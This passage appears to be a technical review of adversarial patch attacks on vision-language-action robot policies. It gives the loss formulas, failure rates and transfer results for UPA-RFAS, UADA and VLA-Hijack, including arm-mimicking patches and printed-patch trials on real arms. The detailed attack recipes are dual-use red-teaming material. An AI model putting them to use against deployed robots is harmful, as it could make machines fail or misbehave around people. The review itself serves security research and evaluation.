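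A large sheet can disrupt a robot even without an optimised pattern. *One Patch, Many Policies* tested this in simulation by placing a 25 cm sheet under an object the robot had to handle. A random pattern raised the failure rate of one policy, FastWAM, from 4.5% to 37.75%, and the best optimised pattern raised it to 67.5%. The random pattern had less effect on another policy, LaWAM, whose failure rate rose from 1% to 7.75%.

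The arm is also likely to pass in front of a patch near the objects it handles. An arm that looks 10 cm wide would hide about 45% of a 22 cm sheet as it crossed the middle, leaving less visible area than an uncovered 3% patch. *One Patch, Many Policies* accounts for this by comparing the sheet's depth with the scene's at every pixel and drawing the patch only where nothing is in front of it.

An attack can still work when objects cover part of the patch. In Huang and colleagues' 50-trial tests, where objects stood on the patch, the attack success rates were 34% and 38%, close to the 5 out of 15 (33%) for an uncovered patch. However, the patches were different, and stationary objects may be easier to allow for than a moving arm.

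### What random changes in training cover

Attackers try to prepare a patch for these losses with expectation over transformation, which optimizes the patch over many random changes. *AdvScene* (2026) lists rotation, scaling, shifts of position, perspective and brightness as common ones. Lu and colleagues kept Wang and colleagues' shear and rotation, and added random positions and changes to the image of at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

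Shear and rotation hardly change a patch's size. Wang and colleagues' transformation multiplies its area by

1 − shₓ · sh_y

where shₓ and sh_y are the two random shear values. If both stay within 0.2, the area changes by at most 4%. Their patches therefore never met the equivalent of a camera placed much closer or farther away.

The table shows which losses each kind of random change can prepare a patch for.

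| Loss | Shear and rotation | Brightness and noise | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper turned on the table | Yes | No | |
| Slanted view | Partly | No | Full perspective mapping |
| Change of distance | No | No | Random scaling |
| Colours the printer cannot make | No | No | Measured palette or learned colour mapping |
| Coloured light, white balance | No | Very little | Photographs under the real lighting |
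| Overexposure and gloss | No | Only if training includes clipping | Lower exposure, matte paper |
| Sensor noise | No | Yes | |
| Blur and shrinking | Slightly, through resampling | No | Coarser patterns, random blur |
| Arm in front of the patch | No | No | Drawing the patch behind the arm |

Allowing more noise does not necessarily make a patch more effective. When Lu and colleagues raised their noise limit from 2 to 4, the failure rate rose from 38.5% to 42%, but at 16 it was 38.5% again. With about 400 attempts per setting, these differences could easily be due to chance. This noise differs from ordinary sensor noise because the software chooses it to work against the patch.

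Huang and colleagues mapped the patch onto the table with the correct perspective and trained a small neural network to predict how its colours would look after printing and filming. To do this, an attacker may need measurements from the particular robot's surroundings, as well as the patch file and a printer. The attack made the policy GraspVLA complete the attacker's chosen task in about 76% of attempts in simulation, and in 33% to 38% of later trials on a real arm. These rates do not measure how often the robot failed its original task.

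*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses the same two corrections on a small SO-101 arm. With its patch on a wall, the arm picked up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials, or 53%. In simulation, patches made by the same method redirected a policy of the same type in 48% to 51% of attempts, though on different tasks. An older attack succeeded in 4 of 15 trials on the real arm. If the two patches were equally effective, a gap that large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

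So printing does not always ruin an attack on a robot. It is unknown how much the corrections helped, because neither set of real trials compares a corrected patch with an otherwise identical one made without the corrections.

### Lu and colleagues' explanation

Lu and colleagues say physical transfer is harder because of noise, perspective distortion, clutter, blur, smoothing of the robot's path and mechanical slack. Other researchers have tested blur and perspective separately, but on detectors and segmentation models. Both therefore probably weaken a printed patch shown to a robot, but these experiments don't show by how much. The evidence that clutter matters is weaker, because Lu and colleagues' real and simulated training videos also differ in their robots, tasks and cameras. Huang and colleagues added, removed and rearranged objects on their printed patches and found that the attack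 still worked, so clutter alone does not stop every patch.

Smoothing and mechanical slack may weaken a patch's effect on a real arm, but this is conjecture. If a controller averages five commands in a row, independent random errors shrink to about 45% of their size, so a patch that makes the arm jitter would lose much of its effect. Averaging does not shrink a steady error, so a patch that keeps pulling the arm to the left would lose none. Slack in the joints or a soft gripper might compensate for an error of a few millimetres, but not one of several centimetres.

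Lu and colleagues' printed-patch trial does not support this part of their explanation, since the real robot failed every time the patch was in view. But the trial apparently had only nine attempts, too few to rule out that the real arm absorbs some errors. Sending the same wrong commands to a simulated arm and a real one, with no patch or camera, would measure the effect directly.

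## Making one patch work on several policies

The printed-patch trial takes up one paragraph in the paper by Lu and colleagues, which appeared online in November 2025 and then at CVPR 2026, another leading computer vision conference. Most of the paper is about whether a patch made on one policy works against others. Older patches lose much of their effect when used on a different policy. UADA patches that made OpenVLA fail every LIBERO task caused a failure rate of at most 59% in OpenVLA-OFT, a close relative.

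Lu and colleagues named their attack UPA-RFAS, short for "Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics". It is not a version of UPA, the direction-changing attack by Wang and colleagues. Lu's team always used OpenVLA-7B as the surrogate. To train patches in simulation, they used the copy fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite. To train patches on real video, they used the original model with recordings from BridgeData V2. They then attacked π0 and two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT.

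UADA and its relatives score a patch by the movements it causes, which ties the patch to how one policy produces movements. UPA-RFAS scores a patch mainly by its earlier effect on the features, which are the lists of numbers that the image encoders and projector pass to the language model.

### Moving the features

Let z be the surrogate's features for an original image and z̃ its features for the same image with the patch. One loss that the attacker tries to maximize is ‖z̃ − z‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes in all the feature values.

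Another loss concerns the direction of the change. It reuses InfoNCE, which researchers normally minimise to teach a network that two versions of an image belong together. UPA-RFAS maximises it, which drives the two versions apart:

contrastive loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ)/τ) ]

N is the number of images in a batch, sim is cosine similarity, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences. Lu and colleagues used batches of two and τ = 0.07, so the loss compares each original image with its own patched version and with one other patched image.

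Suppose an original image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.8 to the patched version of another scene. The loss is then 0.21. If the patch lowers the 0.9 to 0.7, the loss rises to 1.64. If both similarities fall by the same amount, the loss does not change. To raise the loss, a patch must therefore remove whatever makes one scene's features different from another's, and a general disturbance is not enough.

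### What the theory guarantees

Shifting the surrogate's features is useful only if the target's features shift too. To measure how closely the two correspond, Lu and colleagues ran the same images through a surrogate and a target, neither of which they name, and fitted a linear map from the surrogate's features to the target's. The map explained about 65% of the variance in the target's features (R² ≈ 0.654). The remaining error is fairly large, typically about 59% of the features' standard deviation (√(1 − 0.654)).

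They then assume that the target's features equal the surrogate's features multiplied by a matrix A, plus a remainder, and that adding a patch changes the remainder by at most ε. Subtracting the original image's features from the patched image's gives

Δg = Δz · A + Δe

where Δz is the shift in the surrogate, Δg is the shift in the target and Δe is the change in the remainder. A matrix scales some directions more than others. Its smallest singular value, σmin, is the scaling factor for the direction it shrinks the most, so Δz · A is at least σmin times as long as Δz. The remainder can cancel no more than ε of that length, which leaves

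‖Δg‖ ≥ σmin · ‖Δz‖ − ε

For example, if the surrogate's features shift by 10, σmin is 0.5 and ε is 2, the target's features must shift by at least 3. Doubling the surrogate's shift to 20 raises that minimum to 8, so the attacker has reason to make the surrogate's shift as large as possible.

But if σmin is only 0.1, the minimum for a shift of 10 is −1, which guarantees nothing because a length is never negative. If σmin is zero, the minimum is −ε however far the patch moves the surrogate.

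σmin is quite likely to be near zero. OpenVLA's language model receives 4,096 numbers for each image tile, and σmin is small if even one direction in that 4,096-dimensional space carries over badly. Lu and colleagues report neither σmin nor ε. They report that the best-matched directions in the two models correlate almost perfectly, but σmin depends on the worst-matched direction. They also describe the models' shared structure as low-dimensional, which suggests that many other directions match poorly.

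The attack can still work when the bound is useless. Suppose A has two directions, with scaling factors of 0.9 and 0.05, and ε is 1. A shift of 10 along the well-matched direction moves the target's features by 8 to 10, while the same shift along the other direction moves them by at most 1.5. The bound is −0.5 in both cases because it does not depend on which direction the patch uses. Running patched images through both encoders and comparing the shifts would be more informative, but the paper reports no such measurement.

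The bound also applies to features rather than actions. The formula leaves out the language model and the action head, which turn those features into actions. A shift in features doesn't necessarily make the policy fail, since moving a cup across the table also shifts them and a good policy handles that.

### Hardening the surrogate

Studies of image classifiers have found that adversarial images transfer better when the attacker makes them on a model trained to resist attacks. Training a VLA this way would take a lot of data and computing, and could make it worse at its tasks. Lu and colleagues instead imitate the effect by changing the images.

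In each round, the software holds the patch fixed and looks for the faint change to the image that best cancels the patch's effect on the features. This search takes eight steps and can change each colour value by at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The software then keeps that change fixed and updates the patch 50 times to overcome it. Over 2,000 rounds, it updates the patch 100,000 times.

(One sentence in the paper confines the faint change to the patch's area. It would do nothing there, because the pasted patch would overwrite it. The published algorithm adds it to the whole image.)

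### Attracting attention and changing the meaning

Two more losses are specific to models that combine images with language. When the language model processes a word of the instruction, it gives each image tile a weight, called attention, that determines how much the tile contributes. The attention loss favors patches that receive more of this weight. It uses the model's last two layers and the 30% of words with the most attention on the unpatched image. These words are a stand-in for the ones that matter most to the movement.

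For each of these words, the software converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%, then subtracts the shares without the patch from the shares with it. The attacker maximises

attention loss = d_patch − 0.8 · max(0, d_other) − max(0, 0.1 − (d_patch − top_other))

Here d_patch is the total gain of the tiles under the patch, d_other is the total gain of all other tiles, and top_other is the largest gain of any single tile outside the patch. If the patch's share rises from 5% to 40% and no other tile gains more than 2 points, d_patch is 0.35 and exceeds top_other by at least 0.33. That is above the required 0.1, so the score is 0.35. The 0.8 penalty is zero in this example and whenever the attack is working, because shares always total 100% and the other tiles can gain overall only if the patch loses.

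The semantic loss changes what the patch appears to mean:

semantic loss = log Σₖ exp(v · pₖ / 0.3) − 0.5 · v · t

The vector v is the average feature of the tiles under the patch, the vectors pₖ represent short phrases such as "pick up", "open" and "left", and t represents the user's instruction. All have length 1. Maximising this loss moves v towards whichever phrases it already resembles and away from the instruction. Lu and colleagues expect different policies to represent such phrases in much the same way, which should help the patch transfer.

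The final objective is the total change, plus 10 times the contrastive loss, plus the attention loss, plus half the semantic loss.

### Failure rates on other policies

The table gives failure rates measured in the simulator and averaged across the four LIBERO suites. Lu and colleagues tested six attacks from Wang and colleagues for comparison, and "Best older attack" is the most harmful of these. The OpenVLA row is the white-box case.

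| Victim | No patch | Best older attack, trained in simulation | UPA-RFAS, trained in simulation | Best older attack, trained on real video | UPA-RFAS, trained on real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 97.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 1.75% | 58.75% | 94.25% | 35% | 59.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 3% | 39.25% | 56.5% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
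| π0 | 8% | 11.5% | 14% | 11% | 16.5% |

UPA-RFAS outperforms the older attacks on OpenVLA-OFT but not on OpenVLA itself, where those attacks already cause total failure. The OpenVLA-OFT results show that a patch can still work when the action head changes but the backbone stays the same.

The transfer to π0 is much weaker. The failure rate rises by 6 points with the patch trained in simulation and by 8.5 points with the one trained on real video. Each figure is based on 400 attempts, so these increases are probably not due to chance, but π0 still completes more than 83% of its tasks. The abstract's claim that the attack "consistently transfers across models" suggests much stronger results than these.

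The averages for the separately tuned models also obscure large differences between task suites. The UPA-RFAS patch, trained in simulation, caused 97% failure on Long, but 34% on Spatial, 57% on Object and 38% on Goal. The surrogate had also been fine-tuned on Long, so it had learned the same tasks as the victim model. Four of the older attacks also reached 96% or 97% on that suite. Without Long, UPA-RFAS averages 43% failure and the best older attack 20%, so the new attack's advantage is larger on tasks the surrogate had not learned.

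In the Goal suite, however, an older attack did more damage than UPA-RFAS in three of the four comparisons on OpenVLA-OFT. With patches trained on real video, for instance, UADA made the separately tuned Goal model fail 39% of the time, compared with 24% for UPA-RFAS.

It is unclear why the single model for all suites is so much easier to attack. Lu and colleagues write that the separately tuned models are farther from the surrogate, but they do not measure the distance.

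The transfer tables have no control patch, so the weakest older attack again serves as a substitute. Among patches trained on real video, it raised the failure rate of the separately tuned models from 3% to 9.75%, so covering part of the view probably explains at most 7 points of the increase to 38.5%. On π0, the failure rate stayed at 8% with one older patch and was 6.5% with another, so the small increase with UPA-RFAS probably comes from its pattern.

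Another team, Wang, Xu and Li (2026), reproduced the result for closely related policies in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They optimised a UPA-RFAS patch on the Spatial suite alone, and OpenVLA then failed every attempt in all four suites. Most of the older attacks did about as well in the same test, so it confirms that patches transfer easily between tasks on OpenVLA but does not show that the new losses are needed.

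### Which parts of the attack matter

Lu and colleagues removed one part of the attack at a time, trained patches on real video with the remaining parts, and tested them against the separately tuned OpenVLA-OFT models.

| Version of the attack | Task failure rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 38.5% |
| Without the inner loop | 37.75% |
| Without the attention loss | 37.5% |
| Without the semantic loss | 36.5% |
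| Without the total-change loss | 36% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 29.25% |
| Without either feature loss | 14.25% |
| Semantic loss with action phrases only | 28.75% |
| Semantic loss with direction words only | 25% |

Most of the effect comes from the two feature losses, and the contrastive loss contributes more than the total-change loss. This fits the idea that the direction of a shift matters more than its size. (Without either feature loss, the inner loop has nothing to minimise, so that version lacks it too.)

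There is little evidence that the other parts help. The victim failed three fewer times in 400 attempts without the inner loop, four fewer without the attention loss, and eight fewer without the semantic loss. Differences this small could easily arise by chance, especially as each result seems to come from a single patch, and patches vary with the random numbers used in the search. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained its own attack four times with different random seeds. Compared with an unpatterned version, the attack raised π0.5's failure rate by 32 to 45.5 percentage points, depending on the seed.

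The choice of phrases seems to matter more than the semantic loss itself. With only action phrases or only direction words, the attack did worse than with no semantic loss at all. Lu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of phrase work well together. Judging by their figures, a badly chosen set may weaken the attack more than a good set strengthens it.

The weight of the contrastive loss made little difference. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the failure rate from 36.25% to 38.5%.

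Larger patches cause more failures on average, which the paper calls a clear monotonic trend, but the individual suites are erratic:

| Share of image | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21% | 14% | 12% | 34% |
| 5% | 31% | 26% | 24% | 73% |
| 7% | 72% | 22% | 65% | 85% |
| 10% | 59% | 94% | 65% | 99% |

When the patch size increases from 7% to 10%, the failure rate rises from 22% to 94% in the Object suite but falls from 72% to 59% in Spatial. Each search probably finds a different pattern that happens to suit some tasks better than others, since size alone can hardly explain these opposite changes. Measuring the effect of size would require several patches at each size, with a control for each size.

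### Retests with control patches

Two later studies used LIBERO to test UPA-RFAS on other policies and to measure the effect of an unoptimised patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026) reported results for π0-FAST, and Liu and colleagues (November 2026) reported results for π0 and π0.5.

| Victim | No patch | Control patch | UPA-RFAS | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% (ordinary picture) | 26.0% | 5.2 points |
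| π0 | 10.25% | 27.5% (noise) | 36.75% | 9.25 points |
| π0.5 | 6% | 13.5% (noise) | 16.5% | 3 points |

On π0-FAST, more than half of the increase came from covering part of the view. The average gap of 5.2 points also varied by suite, with 10.2 points in Goal and only 0.6 in Long. If the UPA-RFAS figure comes from 400 attempts, as its whole-number suite results suggest, chance would produce an average gap this large only a few times in a hundred. But the control was an ordinary picture. A patch of random noise, which looks more like an adversarial pattern, might have caused more or fewer failures. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also does not name the surrogate used to make the patch.

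π0-FAST outputs tokens, as OpenVLA does, and π0 does not. If the action head were the main obstacle to transfer, UPA-RFAS should do noticeably better on π0-FAST than on π0. It does not, which points towards their shared PaliGemma backbone as the obstacle. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different controls and placed the patches differently.

For π0, Liu and colleagues ran the official UPA-RFAS code with a copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the Spatial suite, and pasted the same patch into both of the robot's camera views. The 9.25-point gap between this patch and noise is unlikely to be chance. It may understate the pattern's effect, because each noise patch was 57 pixels wide and the UPA-RFAS patch only 50, so the noise covered 30% more area.

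The noise patches alone raised π0's failure rate by 17 points, more than twice the increase that Lu and colleagues found for their optimised patch on the same kind of policy. Placement probably explains the difference. Lu and colleagues chose positions that left the objects visible, whereas Liu and colleagues picked new positions at random for each attempt and used both cameras, so their patches must sometimes have hidden the object or the gripper.

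The 3-point gap on π0.5 could easily be due to chance. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* found similarly weak transfer to that policy with a cut-down version of the attack.

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, an attack by Xu and colleagues was stronger than UPA-RFAS. It disrupts only the representations of image and text, and it made π0 fail 50.75% of the time and π0.5 31.75%. Its patches had the same size and positions as the noise, so their pattern accounts for about 23 percentage points of the failure rate for π0 and 18 for π0.5. The attack had some advantages over UPA-RFAS, including larger patches, a separate patch for each camera and a different surrogate, OpenVLA-OFT. Still, its results are evidence that a patch made on a relative of OpenVLA can work on the π models.

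The size of the attacked area seems to be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues also used the UPA-RFAS losses, except the attention loss, to design a simulated tablecloth of 60 by 40 cm. It made π0 fail 74.75% of the time, compared with 44% for tablecloths with random patterns of similar strength. For π0.5, the figures were 35.75% and 13.6%. The cloth filled roughly 12% to 24% of the main camera's view and 23% to 41% of the wrist camera's, far more than a 5% patch. They again used OpenVLA-OFT as the surrogate, so the larger area may not be the only reason it did better.

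None of these studies repeated the test on OpenVLA-OFT, where UPA-RFAS had its most striking results, so the 94.25% figure comes only from one team's 400 attempts, which had no control patch.

### The test on a real arm

Lu and colleagues also printed a patch and showed it to a real robot. The robot attempted three tasks three times each and failed every time. The paper describes the tasks only as grasping, placement and manipulation. Lu and colleagues "qualitatively assess" the patches, using videos and a figure in which the robot completes the tasks without the patch and fails them with it.

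The appendix does not name the arm or its policy. It also leaves out the print size, the camera, whether the patch came from simulation or real video, and how often the robot failed without a patch, and it reports no control patch. Lu and colleagues call the setting black-box, but a reader cannot tell how closely the victim policy was related to the surrogate, which matters because a fine-tuned copy of OpenVLA would be a far easier target than π0.

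Nine failures are too few to estimate the true failure rate precisely, but the robot failed more often than the simulator results would suggest. In LIBERO, patches trained on real video made OpenVLA-OFT fail in 38.5% to 59.75% of attempts, and those patches lost nothing to printing. Perhaps the policy on the real robot was more similar to the surrogate than OpenVLA-OFT was, the printed patch filled more of the view, or the robot's policy was unreliable even without the patch.

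Lu and colleagues add that the patch's position did not matter, because the tasks failed with patches in different places across three trials. If the patch works anywhere in view, an attacker would not need to know the scene in advance. But the trials had no control patch, so something other than the pattern may have caused the failures.

### What the patches look like

Lu and colleagues observed that UADA patches come to resemble the robot's gripper, whether the training images are simulated or real. They regard this as a weakness, because a pattern copied from one robot's appearance may not work on another. They say their own patch "avoids object mimicry" and that this partly explains why it transfers better.

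UPA-RFAS's designers judged by eye that its patches do not resemble a robot arm. Wang, Xu and Li examined how a policy's image encoder represents the patches. They compared the features of each image tile with the typical features of the robot arm and of the background, and found that a UADA patch produces strongly robot-like features where it lies, as if a second arm were in the scene. They report similar effects for UPA-RFAS but give no figure. A UPA-RFAS patch may therefore look abstract to a person but still resemble a robot arm in the encoder's features, and this resemblance may explain some of its transfer between policies.

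## Patches that resemble the arm, and transfer between robot bodies

Wang and colleagues did not set out to make patches that look like robots, but some of theirs came to resemble the joints of an arm. They suggest that each policy had learned from a single robot seen from a few camera positions, so the robot's appearance became an unusually strong cue. If so, training on several robots might remove the weakness. But OpenVLA's developers trained the original model on recordings of many kinds of robot, and one of the gripper-like UADA patches that Lu and colleagues describe was made on that model. (The images used to make it all came from BridgeData V2, which shows only one kind of arm.)

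Lu and colleagues expect the resemblance to hinder transfer, but Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that it should help, because every policy has to recognise a robot arm.

### Why a false arm might mislead a policy

OpenVLA outputs movements rather than destinations, so it needs the hand's position relative to the object, which it can get only from the camera image. Suppose the hand is 10 cm to the left of a carrot and an arm-like patch is 20 cm to the right of the carrot. A policy that mistakes the patch for the hand will move left, away from the carrot. Because the patch doesn't move, the policy repeats the mistake at every step. π0 and π0.5 also receive readings from the robot's joints, so they have less need to find the hand in the image.

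In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much policies depend on seeing the arm by replacing parts of the image with background. Removing the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 69 percentage points, compared with 48 for removing the target object. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 depended most on the target object, losing about 60 and 76 points without it. Hiding the gripper also harmed π0.5 substantially, but hiding only the rest of the arm harmed it much less. The hypothesis therefore fits OpenVLA better than the other two models.

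Wang, Xu and Li added a second, natural-looking robot arm, with no optimised pattern, to the images in LIBERO. OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 32% to 96%, and π0's from 8% to about 55%. This is the most direct evidence that a false arm can mislead a policy. A control, such as an equally large object that is not a robot, would make the evidence stronger, because any large addition might hide part of the scene or make it unfamiliar.

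### How VLA-Hijack makes a patch

VLA-Hijack tries to weaken the features of the real arm and make the patch look like an arm to the model. For the first aim, it minimises

suppression loss = Σ W · cos(z̃, z) / Σ W

The sums run over the image tiles, and z and z̃ are again the features without and with the patch. The weight W depends on S, the attention that the tile receives in the last layer of the image encoder:

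W = 1 + 2 · (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

Tile weights range from 1 for the least-attended tile to 3 for the most-attended, so changing the features of the most-attended tile counts three times as much as changing those of the least-attended.

For the second aim, the software alternates between two losses, switching every five steps. One rewards the tiles under the patch for resembling the model's representations of words such as "robot", "arm", "claw" and "end-effector". The other compares them with a picture of the arm:

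visual loss = 1 − average of cos(z̃ⱼ, v)

Here j runs over the tiles under the patch, and v is the average feature of the tiles that show the real arm, as identified by the segmentation model SAM 3. The total loss is the suppression loss plus 0.2 times whichever of the other two losses is active.

Fu and colleagues made one patch using the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, and another using the original OpenVLA with BridgeData V2. They tested both patches, each covering 5% of the image, on 12 policies, with four copies each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, one per LIBERO suite. Unlike OpenVLA, CronusVLA uses several successive frames and produces continuous movements.

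### Failure rates on twelve policies

The table averages the results over the four suites, with 500 attempts in each. "UADA" is the version that attacks all three position numbers. All the results come from the simulator, and Fu and colleagues report no trials with a printed patch.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
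| Ordinary picture of a robot arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| UADA, trained in simulation | 97.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| VLA-Hijack, trained in simulation | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% |
| UADA, trained on real video | 35.9% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| VLA-Hijack, trained on real video | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

The transfer to UniVLA is strong, and the noise control shows that very little of it comes from covering part of the view. But it varied between task suites, with the patch trained in simulation causing 100% failure in UniVLA's Object suite and only 25.2% in its Goal suite. In the other direction, patches made on the four copies of UniVLA caused OpenVLA to fail 78% to 96% of the time, but CronusVLA only 14% to 19%.

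CronusVLA may resist the patch because it takes several frames as input. The real arm moves between frames while the patch stays still, which could help a policy distinguish them. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Wang, Xu and Li independently confirmed that VLA-Hijack works on OpenVLA, with failure rates of 93% to 100%. They also report an average failure rate of about 79% on π0. But they evidently made that patch using π0 itself, so the result does not show that a patch can transfer from OpenVLA's family to the π models.

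The claim that VLA-Hijack is three times as effective as older attacks on real video is less secure, because it relies on unusually weak versions of those attacks. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a UADA patch trained on real video made OpenVLA fail 35.9% of the time, barely more than noise did. Wang and colleagues had reported a 100% failure rate for the same attack, dataset and victims. Fu and colleagues also measured only 48.9% for UPA trained on the Spatial suite, where Wang, Xu and Li measured about 95%. The older attacks may have needed longer training, since Fu and colleagues ran 500 rounds and the original study ran 2,000.

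### How much the false arm contributes

VLA-Hijack's success does not by itself show that policies mistake the patch for their arm. When Fu and colleagues removed the suppression loss, the attack on UniVLA fell almost to the level of the baselines, so a patch optimised only to resemble an arm was nearly harmless. They attribute this to the real arm, which was still visible and continued to dominate the model's attention.

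Another explanation is that the suppression loss damages features across the image, not just those of the arm. Its weights come from an attention map rather than the arm's outline, and in Fu and colleagues' own example, attention also falls on the target object. Every other tile still has a weight of at least 1. Wang, Xu and Li found that the finished patch weakened the features of the real arm but also changed features across much of the image, so the policy might fail because it can no longer recognise the carrot.

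Making the patch look like an arm probably strengthens the attack. Fu and colleagues report that the attack became noticeably weaker when they removed either the word loss or the visual loss. The average failure rate on UniVLA was 74.25% when these losses had a weight of 0.2, compared with 64.25% at 0.1 and 66% at 0.5. The ablation they describe does not remove both losses together, so it gives no failure rate for suppression alone.

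The ordinary picture of an arm is a cleaner test because it was not optimised with a suppression loss. It raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 18 points more than noise did, and by 39 points more in the Spatial suite. The difference was only 3.5 points on UniVLA and 0.5 on CronusVLA. Fu and colleagues stress that the picture did more damage than several optimised attacks, but in the real-video comparison those attacks were the weak versions described above. The picture's effect on OpenVLA fits Shi and colleagues' finding that OpenVLA depends heavily on seeing the robot, but it gives little reason to think that all policies share this weakness.

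Wang, Xu and Li made UADA patches with an added penalty for changing the features of the image tiles that show the robot. As they increased the penalty, the attack weakened until it did about as much harm as random noise. They conclude that disturbing the robot's features is an important part of the attack. That is plausible, but a patch affects features across the whole image, so a penalty on any large group of tiles might weaken it. Penalising changes to an equal number of background tiles would show whether the robot's tiles matter more than others. The experiment also covered only OpenVLA in the Spatial suite.

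### Other policies with the same arm

Most of the transfer in the table is between policies rather than between robots. LIBERO always shows the same simulated Franka Panda, so the arm doesn't change when a patch trained there on OpenVLA is tested there on UniVLA.

A patch does not need to imitate an arm to transfer under these conditions. *One Patch, Many Policies* reports that patches made on FastWAM raised LaWAM's average failure rate in LIBERO from 1% to between 58% and 63%, depending on the version of the attack. Patches from four competing attacks raised it to between 11.5% and 44%. The new patches also outperformed those attacks on Cosmos Policy, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Success against a new policy is therefore weak evidence for the false-arm hypothesis, because patches designed in other ways also transfer.

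### From a WidowX to a Franka

The robot does change when an attacker trains a patch on real video from BridgeData V2 and tests it in LIBERO. The video shows a WidowX 250, a small black arm with six joints, while LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda, which is larger, mostly white, and has seven joints. A patch that works by resembling one particular arm should therefore lose some of its effect in LIBERO.

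VLA-Hijack's patch was almost as effective when trained on real-robot data from BridgeData V2 as when trained in the LIBERO simulator. The LIBERO patch caused an average failure rate of 61.6% across 11 policies, and the BridgeData V2 patch caused 60.4% on the same 11. Both averages exclude the Spatial copy of OpenVLA, which was the surrogate in simulation. Fu and colleagues conclude that the patch captures a general concept of a robot arm that applies to both real and simulated robots.

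We would also expect this result if resemblance hardly mattered. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* describes patches that do not target the arm, and they too did about equally well with either dataset. On OpenVLA, the strongest version caused a failure rate of 66.8% when trained on LIBERO and 67.1% when trained on BridgeData V2.

Other changes complicate the comparison. The real-video patch was made with different OpenVLA weights and different images, and the camera angle, lighting and background changed along with the arm. The original OpenVLA's training data also included other robots, Frankas among them, so its features may already have represented the two arms similarly. A loss caused by the change of arm could have cancelled a gain from one of the other changes.

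A simpler test would be to paste ordinary pictures of a WidowX, a Franka and some other arm into LIBERO, at the same size and in the same place. If a policy looks for its own arm, which in LIBERO is a Franka, the Franka picture should do the most harm. Fu and colleagues' tables list only one arm picture, so they don't include this comparison.

### Real arms of other types

Wang and colleagues tested printed patches on a UR10e, which appears in neither dataset. Its 43% failure rate is some evidence that a patch can affect a third kind of arm, but it is little evidence about resemblance, because the team ran no matching trial on a Franka or a WidowX. The nine failures that Lu and colleagues report cannot be used for this comparison because their arm is unidentified.

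Two later studies tested other real arms. Wang, Xu and Li used OpenVLA to control a WidowX AI, a different model from the arm in BridgeData V2, and asked it to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. They do not say in their account of the trial whether they printed the patch or pasted it into the camera images, and they report no control patch.

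*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), the larger study, tested π0 on a PiPER tabletop arm with two cameras. It used printed patches made with the attack by Xu and colleagues that disrupts the representations of image and text. The tasks were picking and placing an object, opening a drawer, stacking a cube and a longer task, with 100 physical trials for each task and condition. The average failure rate rose from 32.0% to 79.7%, even though the object positions and camera viewpoints varied. This is much better evidence that a printed patch can disrupt a real robot than nine attempts provide. But the study compared the patches with a clean scene, not a printed control, and the attack is not designed to imitate an arm.

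In all these trials, the arm was only one of several things that differed from the simulator. The PiPER and UR10e trials also used different policies, cameras, tasks and attacks, so a higher failure rate on the PiPER does not mean that the PiPER looks more like the patch.

### Changing the arm and nothing else

No attack study appears to have changed the robot while keeping the policy fixed. Studies that don't involve attacks show how such a test could work and what could go wrong.

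A policy may fail on a new arm even without a patch. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) trained policies on a simulated UR5 and then replaced it with a Fanuc arm. It also tested moving the robot's base and rotating the coordinates of its hand. The paper's own method kept a high success rate without further training, but policies that expressed movements in other ways failed completely. A patch could not have made those policies any worse, so testing whether an attack transfers between arms requires a policy that can already control both.

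Policies designed to work across robots are natural candidates for testing arm-like patches. *Cloak* (2026) adapts π0.5 to new robots by calculating which image tiles the robot's hand covers and masking them in the image encoder, while the policy still receives the joint positions. Because the policy has less need to locate its hand in the image, a false one might not mislead it. But a patch outside the mask might still mislead it, because the patch would be the only hand visible in the input.

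*Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) altered the robot's appearance without replacing the robot, by changing pixels of the robot and background but not those of the target object. Estimates of a drawer's position, read from four models' features, shifted by 11 to 17 mm on average. The robot's appearance can therefore affect how a model represents an object that has not changed. The experiment measured these estimates rather than the robot's movements, so it does not show that a policy would miss the drawer.

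An attack study could use the same approach in LIBERO, giving the Franka the colours and casing of another arm but keeping its joints and controls. It would make one patch resembling each version of the arm and test both patches on both versions, with a noise patch as a control. If resemblance matters, each patch should do more harm to the version it resembles. If both patches do equal harm to both versions, the arm-like pattern is either a general cue for "robot" or a by-product of the search.

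## Attacking a policy through the public model it was built from

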